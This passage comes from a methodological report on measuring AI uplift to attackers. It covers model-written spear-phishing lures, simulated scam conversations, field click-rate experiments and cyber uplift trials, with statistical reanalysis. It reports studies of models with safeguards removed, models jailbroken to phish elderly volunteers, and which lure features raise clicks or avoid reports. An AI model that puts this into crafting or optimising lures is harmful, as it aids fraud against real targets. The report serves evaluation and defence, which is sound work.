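| Personalised | 75.3–92.4% | 8.6% |
| Credible sender | 57.3–87.7% | 15.4% |

Even the older and smaller models score almost 100% on fluency, so the credibility of the supposed sender is a much better way to distinguish the models.

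The judges matched human labels 97.75% of the time on a sample of 150 emails. But about 90% of all the labels across the five models were "yes", so chance alone would have produced much of that agreement.

The real emails are also a weak comparison. Language models had picked them from a larger sample as spear phishing, which the researchers defined as targeted and personalised. But the judges found personalisation in only 8.6% of them, so most were probably ordinary bulk phishing. They also all came from a database of reported phishing, so lures that nobody noticed are missing. The table therefore doesn't show that these models write better lures than a skilled human attacker.

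A judge can also score how much help the attacker gets. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested fourteen models with series of twelve requests about romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, or identity theft. The judge graded how usable each answer was, from 1 for a refusal to 6 for a tool that could carry out the task almost alone. Of all answers, 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. For models with their safeguards removed, the figure was 22.5%, so the overall result reflects refusals as well as ability. Mai and colleagues fixed all the requests in advance, whereas a criminal could respond to a poor answer by asking for changes.

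A spam filter can test only whether a lure would reach the inbox. Mail services also check the sending address and the link, so testing the text alone covers only part of delivery. The tester should run ordinary business emails through the same filter, because a filter that blocks half of those would also block many lures by accident.

Filters that look for harmful content can miss a lure. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used filters on conversations from romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance before asking the victim to invest money. The filters flagged none of the conversations, probably because friendly messages look harmless.

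### People who know they are rating messages

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also asked 70 people in the United States to rate emails. One group saw lures written by models, and the other saw real phishing emails. Each set contained 35 lures, five for each of seven tactics, such as impersonation or a false security warning. Every participant rated three lures and two harmless emails on a scale from 1 (not at all suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious).

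| Group | Average suspicion of lures | Average suspicion of harmless emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written lures | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| Real phishing emails | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |

The gap between 2.75 and 4.44 is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that the models' lures looked more innocent than harmless email, because the researchers tested the difference between the groups and not the gap of 0.36 between those two. The harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and old office email can look odd to someone who doesn't know its context.

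None of the raters was the person a lure was written for, so they could judge whether an email sounded personal but not whether its details were true. The researchers also removed links and personal identifiers, which hid clues that a real recipient might notice. They matched the two sets of lures by tactic rather than by how personal they were, so the real emails may again have been mostly bulk phishing.

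In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 working adults in the United States judge phishing emails written for them. Participants supplied details about their jobs, and GPT-4o wrote each of them eight emails, two at each of four levels of detail. They rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Four emails failed to generate, leaving 1,436 ratings.

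| What the model knew | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the highest level clearly differed from the lowest in participants' willingness to click. The comparison between levels is fairly strong because each participant rated all four, so a generally trusting person raised the scores of every level.

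The percentages are not click rates. Participants chose to open the link 36.9% of the time even though they knew every message was simulated phishing, so they were evidently imagining what they would do if the email were real. They also couldn't choose to ignore an email, as many people would, and they saw no legitimate emails for comparison.

Knowing about the test could bias participants' answers in either direction. Someone looking for fraud may notice a mistake that a busy employee would miss, which makes lures look weaker than they are. But a participant risks nothing by saying they would click, which makes lures look stronger. Without a comparison with real behaviour, an evaluator can't tell which effect is larger.

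### Checking personal details

Personal details can help or harm a lure. Francia and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings, and in 220 of the 329 comments about personal details, participants said the details made an email more convincing. In the other 109, they said the details raised suspicion, usually because the details were wrong or too vague. One participant, for example, received a request about lesson plans but had never written any.

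Every added detail is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each fact in a lure has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. A lure with five facts would then be free of errors 77% of the time, and one with ten only 60%. A test that scores lures by their number of personal details would rank the most detailed one highest, even if the target would spot an error in it.

A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how much a model invents. The judges used by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues marked between 87% and 98% of each model's emails as relevant to the target. But the emails contained 17 to 50 names of people, places, organisations and similar items, most of them made up, and used only one or two details from the target's posts. An invented event may not weaken the lure if the target can't easily check it, but an invented colleague could give it away at once. Scorers should therefore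 sort details into correct, wrong and uncheckable by the target.

Francia and colleagues gave GPT-4o correct facts, which an attacker would have to find first. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report that their automated tool profiled targets accurately in 88% of cases. Testers should score the profiling separately from the writing, because a well-written lure can fail if it is based on a profile of the wrong person. If they invent the targets and build web pages for them, they avoid studying real people and know every correct answer.

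### Sender, language and cost

A lure has to fit the person or organisation it claims to come from. In the emails that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues collected, Llama 3.3 often signed with a nickname such as "ComedyLover", which helps explain why its senders seemed credible only 57% of the time. Even a believable sender may use the wrong channel. In the study by Francia and colleagues, 58 of 62 comments about the channel were negative, often because participants would have expected a call or a Microsoft Teams message. To score whether the channel fits, the tester has to specify how the supposed sender normally contacts the target.

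Good English is also weak evidence that a model can write convincingly to an activist in Cairo or Belgrade. Grammar checks won't catch a grammatical phrase that no local colleague would use, so the raters should speak the target's language and know the setting.

Finally, evaluators should measure how many usable messages an attacker gets for the money. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost of generating an email at $0.002 to $0.004, and their models succeeded in 60% to 94% of attempts. Even at the higher price and the lower success rate, each successful email costs less than a cent ($0.004/0.60). Checking costs far more, at 50 cents an email if the checker earns $15 an hour and spends two minutes on each. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model saves an attacker money should therefore measure how often its messages need checking or rewriting.

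### Conversations that last for days

Attackers often approach journalists and activists through chat apps and talk to them for days before sending anything malicious. A test of single emails leaves out this work, which can occupy most of an operation's staff. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around romance-baiting operations. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact or built trust.

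Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, simulated scam conversations with eight models. Each model played both scammer and victim against every model, including itself, so the results don't rely on a single victim. The 18,648 conversations were in English and Chinese and ran for up to ten turns. Two trained people checked every outcome and overruled the scammer model when it wrongly claimed success.

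The scam succeeded in 4.1% of conversations in one language and 5.4% in the other. The victim recognised the scam in about a third of conversations or slightly more. Most of the others reached no result or broke down. Conversations without a result lasted more than nine turns on average, so the ten-turn limit probably cut off many that could still have succeeded or failed. Outcomes differed between the two languages for every model.

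More than a fifth of the conversations broke down, mostly because of a model's safety training. Excluding them would raise the success rate to roughly 6% or 7%. Yuan and colleagues had already excluded OpenAI's GPT models because they refused from the first message, so the study covers only models that did not refuse at the outset. The models also had to use placeholders instead of real codes and account numbers, so a simulated victim lost nothing by handing one over. The researchers warn against reading their figures as real success rates.

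Gressel and colleagues tested longer conversations with people. Over seven days, 22 participants each chatted with a human operator and a model. They trusted the model more, and 46% (ten people) complied with its request, compared with 18% (four people) for the human. The compliance result therefore depends on a difference of six people, and on how skilled the human operator was.

This experiment did deceive its participants. They had agreed to join a study, but the researchers told them that both partners were people.

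A multi-day test should score more than the final request. Yuan and colleagues simulated victims, who often defended themselves by asking for verification, delaying or insisting on a different channel. The evaluator can record how the model responds to each of these defenses, whether it keeps track of what it wrote three days earlier, and how often a human operator has to step in.

### Ranking models with imperfect tests

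All these methods share a weakness because they measure how convincing a lure seems, which is different from whether people will click on it. A dull newsletter arouses no suspicion, but most people won't open its links. An alarming message about a bank account may look suspicious and still get clicks from people who are afraid to ignore it.

Defenders of tests that send no lures can argue that evaluators often only need to know whether a new model is better than the last one. Suppose three models write lures that 5%, 10% and 15% of real recipients would click. A simulation with click rates of 20%, 40% and 60% is wrong about every rate but ranks the models correctly. Evaluators can also use the same simulated targets for every model, which is hard to arrange with real people.

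This reply is reasonable as long as the test is wrong in the same way for every model. If a judge scores long, polished messages higher, a model that writes them will rise in the ranking whether or not people click. The Llama 3 results suggest that a simulated victim may also favour lures written by the same model that simulates it. Using several victims and judges reduces this favouritism but may not remove the bias towards polish, because models from different companies can share it.

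Cost is a weaker reason to leave people out. Inspect Evals estimated that running its suite of eight tests once would cost $29 to $213 per model. Francia and colleagues paid their 180 participants $5 each, or $900 in total. The greater advantage of simulation is speed, since a developer can repeat a simulation overnight for each new version without recruiting anyone.

Before relying on a test that sends no lures, an evaluator should try it on a small set of lures whose click rates were measured in a field experiment. If the test's ranking matches the click rates, the evaluator can use it to help decide which new models need a study with people. The evaluator should repeat this check from time to time, because a test that could rank the models of 2024 may give all of today's models nearly the same score.

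## Testing lures on real recipients

In a field experiment, researchers send lures to people's ordinary inboxes and count how many recipients open the link. They report the click rate as a share of either emails sent or emails delivered. Anyone who clicks lands on a harmless page that explains the study. These experiments are slow to arrange, and few have used emails that a model tailored to each recipient.

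### Two experiments at universities

Heiding and colleagues used flyers and mailing lists to recruit 101 students and other people with university ties, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants stated their institution and field, and an automated tool then searched the web for more about them. Of the resulting profiles, 88% were accurate, 8% contained little useful information about the right person, and 4% described somebody else.

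Each participant got one email. A message adapted from ordinary spam drew clicks from 12% of its recipients. The click rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that the tool wrote and sent by itself, and 56% for emails that the researchers could correct before sending. The tool wrote its emails with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

The tie between the experts and the tool is less informative than it looks. The experts wrote a single email about a research project, broad enough to suit anyone at a university, and all 24 people in their group received it. In 11 of these emails, the link mistakenly ran over several lines of text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The numbers are too small to show that the mistake helped, but without it, the experts' email might have had a click rate below 54%.

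Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig, as part of the university's phishing training. They started with only email addresses and searched the web, finding public information linked to 4,010 of them. Small language models on the researchers' own hardware turned this information into profiles, picked a suitable invented sender for each person and wrote the emails.

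A senior researcher wrote emails by hand to 100 randomly chosen people from the same 4,010, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write each email. The staff who got no tailored email received a generic one, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password warning written by hand.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
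| Generic, by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by hand | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Tailored, by a model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored, by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

From these figures, Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by a model almost triples the click rate.

### Recomputing the headline figure

The paper gives delivered emails as the base for its click rates. Three rows in the table use that base, but the published 10.0% comes from dividing 330 clicks by the 3,310 emails sent. Dividing by the 3,177 emails delivered gives 10.4%, so the error makes the model look slightly less effective than it was.

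The choice of comparison group matters much more. Everyone who was sent a tailored email had a public profile, while 86% of the people who were sent a generic one did not. Staff with no trace online may do different jobs or rarely read their university mail, and only 3.6% of them clicked. Czybik and colleagues anticipated this problem and sent generic emails to 600 people who did have profiles. Their appendix contains the counts needed for a fairer comparison:

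| Length of public profile | Clicked on a tailored email by a model | Clicked on a generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Among people with a public profile, a tailored email was about 1.8 times as likely to get a click as a generic one (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 2.5), so "almost triples" is too strong. The paper's exact figure of 2.74 matches the ratio produced by adding the hand-written emails to the tailored group and everyone without a profile to the generic group.

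The ratio also depends on which generic email is used for comparison. It is 2.1 against the password warning, which 4.9% of the people with profiles clicked on, and 1.5 against the survey invitation, which 6.8% clicked on. Chance could explain the gap with the survey invitation (p is about 0.07). The appendix gives 4.7% and 6.0% for these two groups because it again divides by emails sent.

Even the figure of 1.8 doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. The tailored emails were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars, so they differed from the generic ones in subject and sender as well as in personal detail. The generic click rate came from one email sent to 2,000 people, which is enough to measure that email precisely but is little evidence about generic emails in general. Two earlier training campaigns at the same university, both in 2024, had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%.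 A better control would be the same conference invitation without the personal details.

The paper also doesn't identify the cause of a difference in delivery rates. Among staff without a profile, 88% of the password warnings arrived but only 79% of the survey invitations did. The researchers had split these people at random, so abandoned addresses should have been equally common in both groups and can't explain a gap that large. Something else stopped about one in ten survey invitations.

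### More information, fewer clicks

Tailoring had almost no measurable effect on people with long public profiles. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased more when they had more material, which made the emails vaguer. Their measurements only weakly support this. The median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others, a difference far too small to halve the click rate by itself.

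People with long profiles may be warier, perhaps because they already get many unsolicited invitations. If they were warier of email in general, they should also have clicked less on the generic messages. They didn't, but with only ten clicks in that group, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The result matters for spyware because its buyers often target journalists and politicians, who tend to have a great deal written about them online. An evaluator concerned with such targets should report their click rate separately.

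### Intervals and sample sizes

A click rate from a small group is a rough estimate. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of recipients, the Wilson method, which also works for small groups, gives the 95% confidence interval as

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For the 24 clicks on 99 hand-written emails at Braunschweig, this range is about 17% to 34%. The table gives ranges for the other groups, calculated with the same formula. Heiding and colleagues mostly report percentages, so the counts shown here were calculated from those.

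| Group | Clicks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding: adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Heiding: human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Heiding: automated tool | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Heiding: tool with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |
| Czybik: tailored by a model | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Czybik: tailored by hand | 24 of 99 | 24.2% | 17–34% |

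Heiding and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that their tool's emails outperformed the adapted spam, but it is too imprecise to show that the tool performs on par with human experts, which is how they describe it. The tool and the experts differed by less than half a percentage point in the sample, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 28 points in the experts' favour to 27 points in the tool's.

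The number of people needed in each group depends mostly on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). Telling a click rate of 4% from one of 10% takes 7.84 × 0.1284 / 0.0036, or about 280 people a group. Telling 10% from 12% takes 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 a group. A developer testing whether a new model had raised the click rate from 10% to 12% would therefore need about 7,700 recipients across the two groups, roughly the entire staff at Braunschweig.

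With 25 people per group, Heiding and colleagues needed a difference of around 35 percentage points or more from 54% to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They had designed the study to detect a large effect, which is reasonable for comparing lures with spam but not for ranking good lures against each other.

Sending each person two different lures would reduce the number of people needed, but anyone who clicks on the first learns about the test. These intervals also don't cover everything that could vary. All the hand-written emails at Braunschweig came from one researcher, so the range of 17% to 34% describes how that person's emails would do with other staff. A different writer's results might fall well outside it.

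### Why one study found 54% and the other 10%

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Paid volunteers | Staff in mandatory training |
| What they expected | Targeted marketing emails | Phishing training in the coming weeks |
| Known at the start | Institution and field | Email address |
| Models | Commercial | Small open-weight models run locally |
| Human writer | One email for the whole group | Seven minutes for each person |
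| Spam filter | On | Switched off for the researchers' server |

Several of these differences would tend to make the Braunschweig staff less likely to click. People who sign up for a study and expect its emails have a reason to open them. The Braunschweig staff had received training materials a week before the first lure and been told to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them. Czybik and colleagues also used weaker models. In a small trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models did.

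The spam filter probably explains little. Switching it off lets more emails arrive, but the click rates count only delivered emails. When the researchers ran their emails through the university's filter, it flagged one of 3,949. Emails from a real attacker's server might be flagged more often, because filters also consider where a message comes from. Heiding and colleagues left the filters on but dropped or reworded spam that the filters had blocked in early trials, so their control rate also covers only messages that get through.

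The two studies agree better on the relative effect of tailoring. In the smaller one, the tool's emails got 4.7 times as many clicks per person as the adapted spam, with an interval from about 1.5 to 14, which overlaps the Braunschweig range of 1.2 to 2.5. The absolute click rates can't be reconciled this way, and neither applies to phishing in general. Czybik and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, mention click rates above 30% for generic model-written emails in some organisations, particularly smaller companies. To measure what a model adds, an evaluator therefore needs a control group drawn from the same people at the same time.

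The two studies got different results when they compared models with human writers. In Czybik and colleagues' study at Braunschweig, the researcher's emails got 2.3 times the click rate of the models' emails. In the smaller study, by Heiding and colleagues, the experts and the tool tied. The simplest explanation is that each study put one side at a disadvantage. Czybik and colleagues compared small local models with a specialist who wrote to each person individually, while Heiding and colleagues compared a strong commercial model with a human email that wasn't tailored to anyone.

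Better models could beat the human result, though Czybik and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. Someone who spends seven minutes on a stranger is far from the limit of human persuasion, and a model could in principle exceed even that limit. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in both experiments, so the gap at Braunschweig is poor evidence of how a current model would compare with the same writer.

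### Older volunteers

Reuters (2025) worked with Fred Heiding to test chatbot-written lures on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that the emails "compromised" 12 of the volunteers (11%), meaning that they opened a link.

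Each volunteer received between one and three emails, 268 in all, so only 4.5% of the emails got a click. This is consistent with 11% of the volunteers clicking: if each email has a 4.5% chance of working and a person receives 2.5 of them on average, about 11% of people will click at least once. Reuters quotes a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' simulated phishing emails fooled employees 5.8% of the time. That is a rate per email, so it should be compared with the 4.5%. The chatbots' emails did slightly worse than Proofpoint's average, though the recipients were very different and Proofpoint may define success differently.

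The experiment had no emails written by people, so it can't show whether the chatbots made any difference. It also can't rank the chatbots. Meta AI's emails got eight clicks out of 91 and ChatGPT's got none out of 33, but a lure with a true click rate of 9% would get no clicks from 33 people about 4% of the time, and this could have happened with any of the five chatbots. The 95% interval for zero out of 33 extends to about 10%. Reuters warned that the study wasn't designed to compare the chatbots.

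The volunteers are still useful because the two university experiments provide little evidence about retired people at home. They knew they had joined a study about emails and got several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. But the reporters probably raised the click rate by choosing the nine best emails. This is realistic, since a criminal would do the same, but it means the result reflects chatbots working with a human editor.

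### What a tailored email costs

Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and estimate the computing for 4,010 tailored emails at about $100, which comes to $0.03 an email. Elsewhere they give a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, or about $0.045 each, without explaining the difference. The commercial models Heiding and colleagues used cost about $0.04 an email, plus $0.01 for the sender's web address.

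The cost per click should be based on emails sent, because the attacker also pays for those that never arrive. At $0.03 an email and one click for every ten sent, each click at Braunschweig cost about $0.30. The seven minutes a person spends on a hand-written email cost about $4 at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use, and $0.26 at their global average of $2.25. With 24 clicks from 100 emails, each click on a hand-written email cost about $17 at the US wage and $1.09 at the global one. The model was therefore cheaper even at the global wage, but by a factor of less than four.

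These figures leave out the work of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building their own took 260 hours, or $16,120. If the Braunschweig system had cost the same and been used only once, building it would have added $49 to the cost of each of the 330 clicks. Its makers also checked every email by hand and removed four, and an attacker who did the same would lose part of the saving.

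Heiding and colleagues estimate how many people an attacker must target before the tool pays for itself:

targets = development cost / (payoff × click rate × conversion rate − cost per email)

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that bring in money. No credible estimate exists for phishing, so the researchers borrowed rates from online marketing, with a middle value of 2.35%. They assume a payoff of $136 and a cost of about $0.09 per email, including a minute of cheap labour. At a click rate of 54%, the attacker breaks even after about 9,900 targets. At the Braunschweig click rate of 10.4%, that rises to about 66,000. If the conversion rate were also 0.6%, the lowest they used, the attacker would lose a little on every email.

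Their claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable deserves similar caution. The calculation counts 30 minutes of labour for every email by the human experts, although all 24 recipients got the same one. Divided among them, that is 75 seconds each, close to the one minute counted for the automated tool. Tailoring emails by hand does take a long time, about 34 minutes when the researchers tried it for four people, but they never measured the click rate of those emails.

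This arithmetic doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to read one activist's messages. Heiding and colleagues exclude espionage from their calculation because its payoff isn't money. An operator about to use an exploit worth $100,000 cares about the click rate, not whether the lure costs three cents or $4.

### From a click to an infection

None of the three experiments measured what happened after the click. An attacker's gain from a click depends on the page it opens. A fake login page works only if the person types a password, and a disguised app has to be downloaded, installed and given permissions, so the click rate overstates the success of both. An exploit in the page needs no further action from the person, but if it worked on only 5% of devices, the 330 clicks at Braunschweig would have produced about 17 infections.

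The device matters too, because an attacker with an iPhone exploit gains nothing when an office worker opens the link on a Windows computer. None of the published click rates is broken down by device, so nobody can tell from them how many phones an attacker would have reached. A future experiment could record the type of device and whether its software was up to date, as long as the groups were large enough that these details didn't identify anyone.

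A click doesn't always mean that the person believed the email. Some people open suspicious links out of curiosity, and some security products open links automatically to inspect them. After the Braunschweig experiment, only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed a questionnaire. Of these, the people who had received a model's tailored email leaned towards agreeing that they had suspected something was wrong. That is too few answers to draw conclusions about the rest, but it is a reason to measure a second step. Researchers could put a login form on the landing page and count how many people begin to fill it in, without storing what they type.

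How useful a given click rate is also depends on how many targets the attacker has. Suppose an attacker needs to get into any one of 20 accounts. At the like-for-like Braunschweig rates, and assuming that people decide independently, the chance of at least one click is 70% with a generic email (1 − 0.9415²⁰) and 89% with a tailored one, so tailoring helps only modestly. For an attacker with a single target, tailoring raises the chance from 5.9% to 10.4%. That is still a poor chance, and this attacker would probably do better to spend weeks in conversation with the target.

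### Counting reports as well as clicks

People who don't click on a lure may ignore it, delete it or report it. The difference matters to an attacker because a report lets a security team block the link, warn other recipients and examine the page behind it. A spyware operator can lose a zero-day this way. Mostafa Al-A'sar, for example, received a link and took it to Access Now, whose helpline could then investigate.

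The Braunschweig experiment has no reporting rate because the university had told staff to delete suspicious emails. Heiding and colleagues asked participants afterwards what had made them suspicious, but didn't test whether they would have alerted anyone. The reports in the rating study by Francia and colleagues were hypothetical. Francia and colleagues name the Braunschweig experiment as the closest field counterpart to their own work, but the two studies used different emails and different people, so the results of one can't be used to correct those of the other.

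A reporting rate can reverse a ranking based on clicks. Suppose 10% of recipients click on lure A and 8% report it, while 7% click on lure B and 0.5% report it. An attacker can try again with someone who ignored the first message, but a report ends the operation. If the target reacts with the same probabilities each time, the chance that a click comes before a report is

click rate / (click rate + reporting rate).

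That is 56% for lure A (10/18) and 93% for lure B (7/7.5). Both figures are too high because a target who gets repeated messages will become suspicious, but B is still the better lure for an attacker who can wait.

For a campaign against many people, the time of the first report matters more than the number of reports. If 1% of recipients report a lure, sending it to 100 people gives a 63% chance of at least one report (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A report within five minutes may protect most of the other recipients, but by the next day nearly everyone who was going to click may have done so. Experimenters should record the time of each click and report, and count how many clicks came before the first report.

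## Measuring what a model adds to a human attacker

To measure a model's uplift, evaluators give similar people the same task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. Researchers call this an uplift trial or a human uplift study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also used "uplift" for improvements from one model version to the next, which can be measured without human participants.

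### Recruiting and dividing the participants

Abusive partners and spyware makers are unlikely to take part in a study, so evaluators recruit people with similar skills. Someone who has never programmed can stand in for an abusive partner. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission, can stand in for an operator at a hack-for-hire firm. These participants match the attackers' skill better than their persistence, because a person obsessed with a former partner may keep trying for weeks, while a volunteer stops when the session ends.

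The evaluator then decides at random who gets the model. If participants choose for themselves, a difference in skill can look like an effect of the model. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a 72-hour contest in which some teams used AI agents under human supervision. About 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Chance can't explain a gap that large between groups of this size. But the teams registered as one kind or the other, and a team that can connect an AI agent to a hacking platform is probably better prepared than most.

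In another design, every participant works both with and without a model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing vulnerable code, gives each participant two tasks with a model and two without, and varies which tasks those are. This design needs fewer people because it compares participants with themselves. But participants may learn something from the model in one task and use it in a later task without the model, which makes the model look less useful than it was.

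### Choosing the control group

The control group represents what the attacker would do without the model. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some of the studies limited the control group to basic web search, while others let it consult human experts or use other software.

The measured gain depends on the baseline. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with web search alone, 25% with search and an older open-weight model, and 35% with search and a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points compared with search alone but only 10 compared with search and the older model. The smaller figure is more useful for deciding whether to release the new model, because attackers will keep the older one either way. But if evaluators compare each model only with its predecessor, a series of small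 gains can add up to a large one without anyone noticing. A trial with all three groups avoids this problem, though it costs more.

It is becoming hard to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. If a fifth of the control group in the example secretly used the new model, 15% of the group would succeed instead of 10%, and the measured gain over search would fall from 25 percentage points to 20. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that evaluators could hand out restricted laptops, or let participants admit to cheating without penalty so that their results can be excluded.

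### Setting the task and the outcome

The task has to be harmless but close to the step that matters in the threat model. If the attacker is an abusive partner, participants could try to produce a program that passes the implant test on the evaluator's own phones. The time limit should also fit the attacker. An hour is enough to test whether a model speeds up a specialist, but a beginner may spend most of it learning the tools.

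Beginners may also need practice with the model. One practitioner who worked at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little at first but succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Since an attacker can spend six months learning, evaluators can train participants beforehand, or record their experience with AI and divide each experience level evenly between the groups.

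Before the trial starts, the evaluator should choose one primary outcome, such as the share of people who complete the whole task. Someone who compares the groups on 20 independent outcomes has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the model does nothing (1 − 0.95²⁰). The evaluator should also keep the model version the same throughout. A practitioner running a cybersecurity study saw nominally the same model begin to refuse more often, which would have made early and late participants impossible to compare.

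### Meta's experiment in 2024

As part of their tests of Llama 3, Wan and colleagues ran an early cyber uplift experiment with 62 Meta employees. Half had experience attacking computer systems, and half were novices with technical backgrounds. Each person spent an hour trying to take full control of a deliberately vulnerable Linux computer, with web search but no language model. They then spent an hour on a second computer, with a version of Llama 3 405B that had no safeguards. Half the participants started with one computer, and half started with the other.

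The researchers divided the attack into four phases, from finding out what was running on the computer to taking full control.

| Group | Change in phases completed with the model | Average time saved per phase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more (39 instead of 32) | 9 min 12 s | 0.34 |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s | 0.75 |

The times compare only people who completed the same phase in both hours. The p-values are for completing phases over time, and neither is small enough to rule out chance. No novice completed all four phases, with or without the model.

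Everyone used the model in the second hour, so the design can't separate the model's effect from the effect of practice. Novices may have done better because they had just spent an hour attacking a similar computer. Tiredness or a meeting after the session could have made them do worse. Wan and colleagues acknowledged these problems, which they could have reduced by giving half the participants the model in the first hour.

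Of the 31 novices, 22 thought they had learned faster with the model, but participants' survey answers were only very weakly related to the time they had saved. A developer who only asked testers whether a model had helped would have got a much more positive answer than the experiment supports.

### A randomised trial with 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and more technical participants attempted three chains of attack tasks. Half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

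On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, but this doesn't mean the true effect was close to zero. If 10% of novices completed the chain without AI, a trial would need about 71 novices in each group, or 142 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 28%, by the same formula as for click rates. The whole trial had only slightly more people than that across all skill levels.

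Hardly anyone completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. The models evidently didn't enable these participants to carry out such attacks, but a task that almost everyone fails can't show whether the models brought them closer. Scores for individual steps are more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to carry on. An attacker who usually gives up at the start might benefit a lot from such help.

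The trial also tested the models with their safeguards on. Half the people with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those people (about 16) needed three or more follow-up messages. Someone using a similarly capable model without safeguards might have gained more.

### Four kinds of gain

A model can help an attacker in several ways, and a single success rate captures only some of them.

| Gain | Example | What the trial has to record |
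|---|---|---|
| New ability | A beginner produces a working implant for the first time | Success on tasks that similar people can't do without the model |
| Higher success | An attacker completes 30 of 50 tasks instead of 28 | Success rates in both groups |
| Less time | An exploit takes two days instead of five | Time spent by everyone, including people who fail |
| More targets per hour | One operator talks to 30 people instead of five | Targets completed per hour of human work |

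Comparisons of completion time can be misleading. In the RAND trial, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed, and the people who finish with a model may differ from those who finish without one.

In an invented trial, each group has ten people and an eight-hour limit. Without the model, only the two fastest people finish, in two hours each. With the model, two equally skilled people finish in one hour each, four slower people finish in five hours each, and the other four fail. The average time among those who finish rises from 2 hours to 3.7, although the model helped six people and harmed nobody. Counting each failure as the full eight hours gives averages of 6.8 hours without the model and 5.4 with it, which reflects the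 benefit much better.

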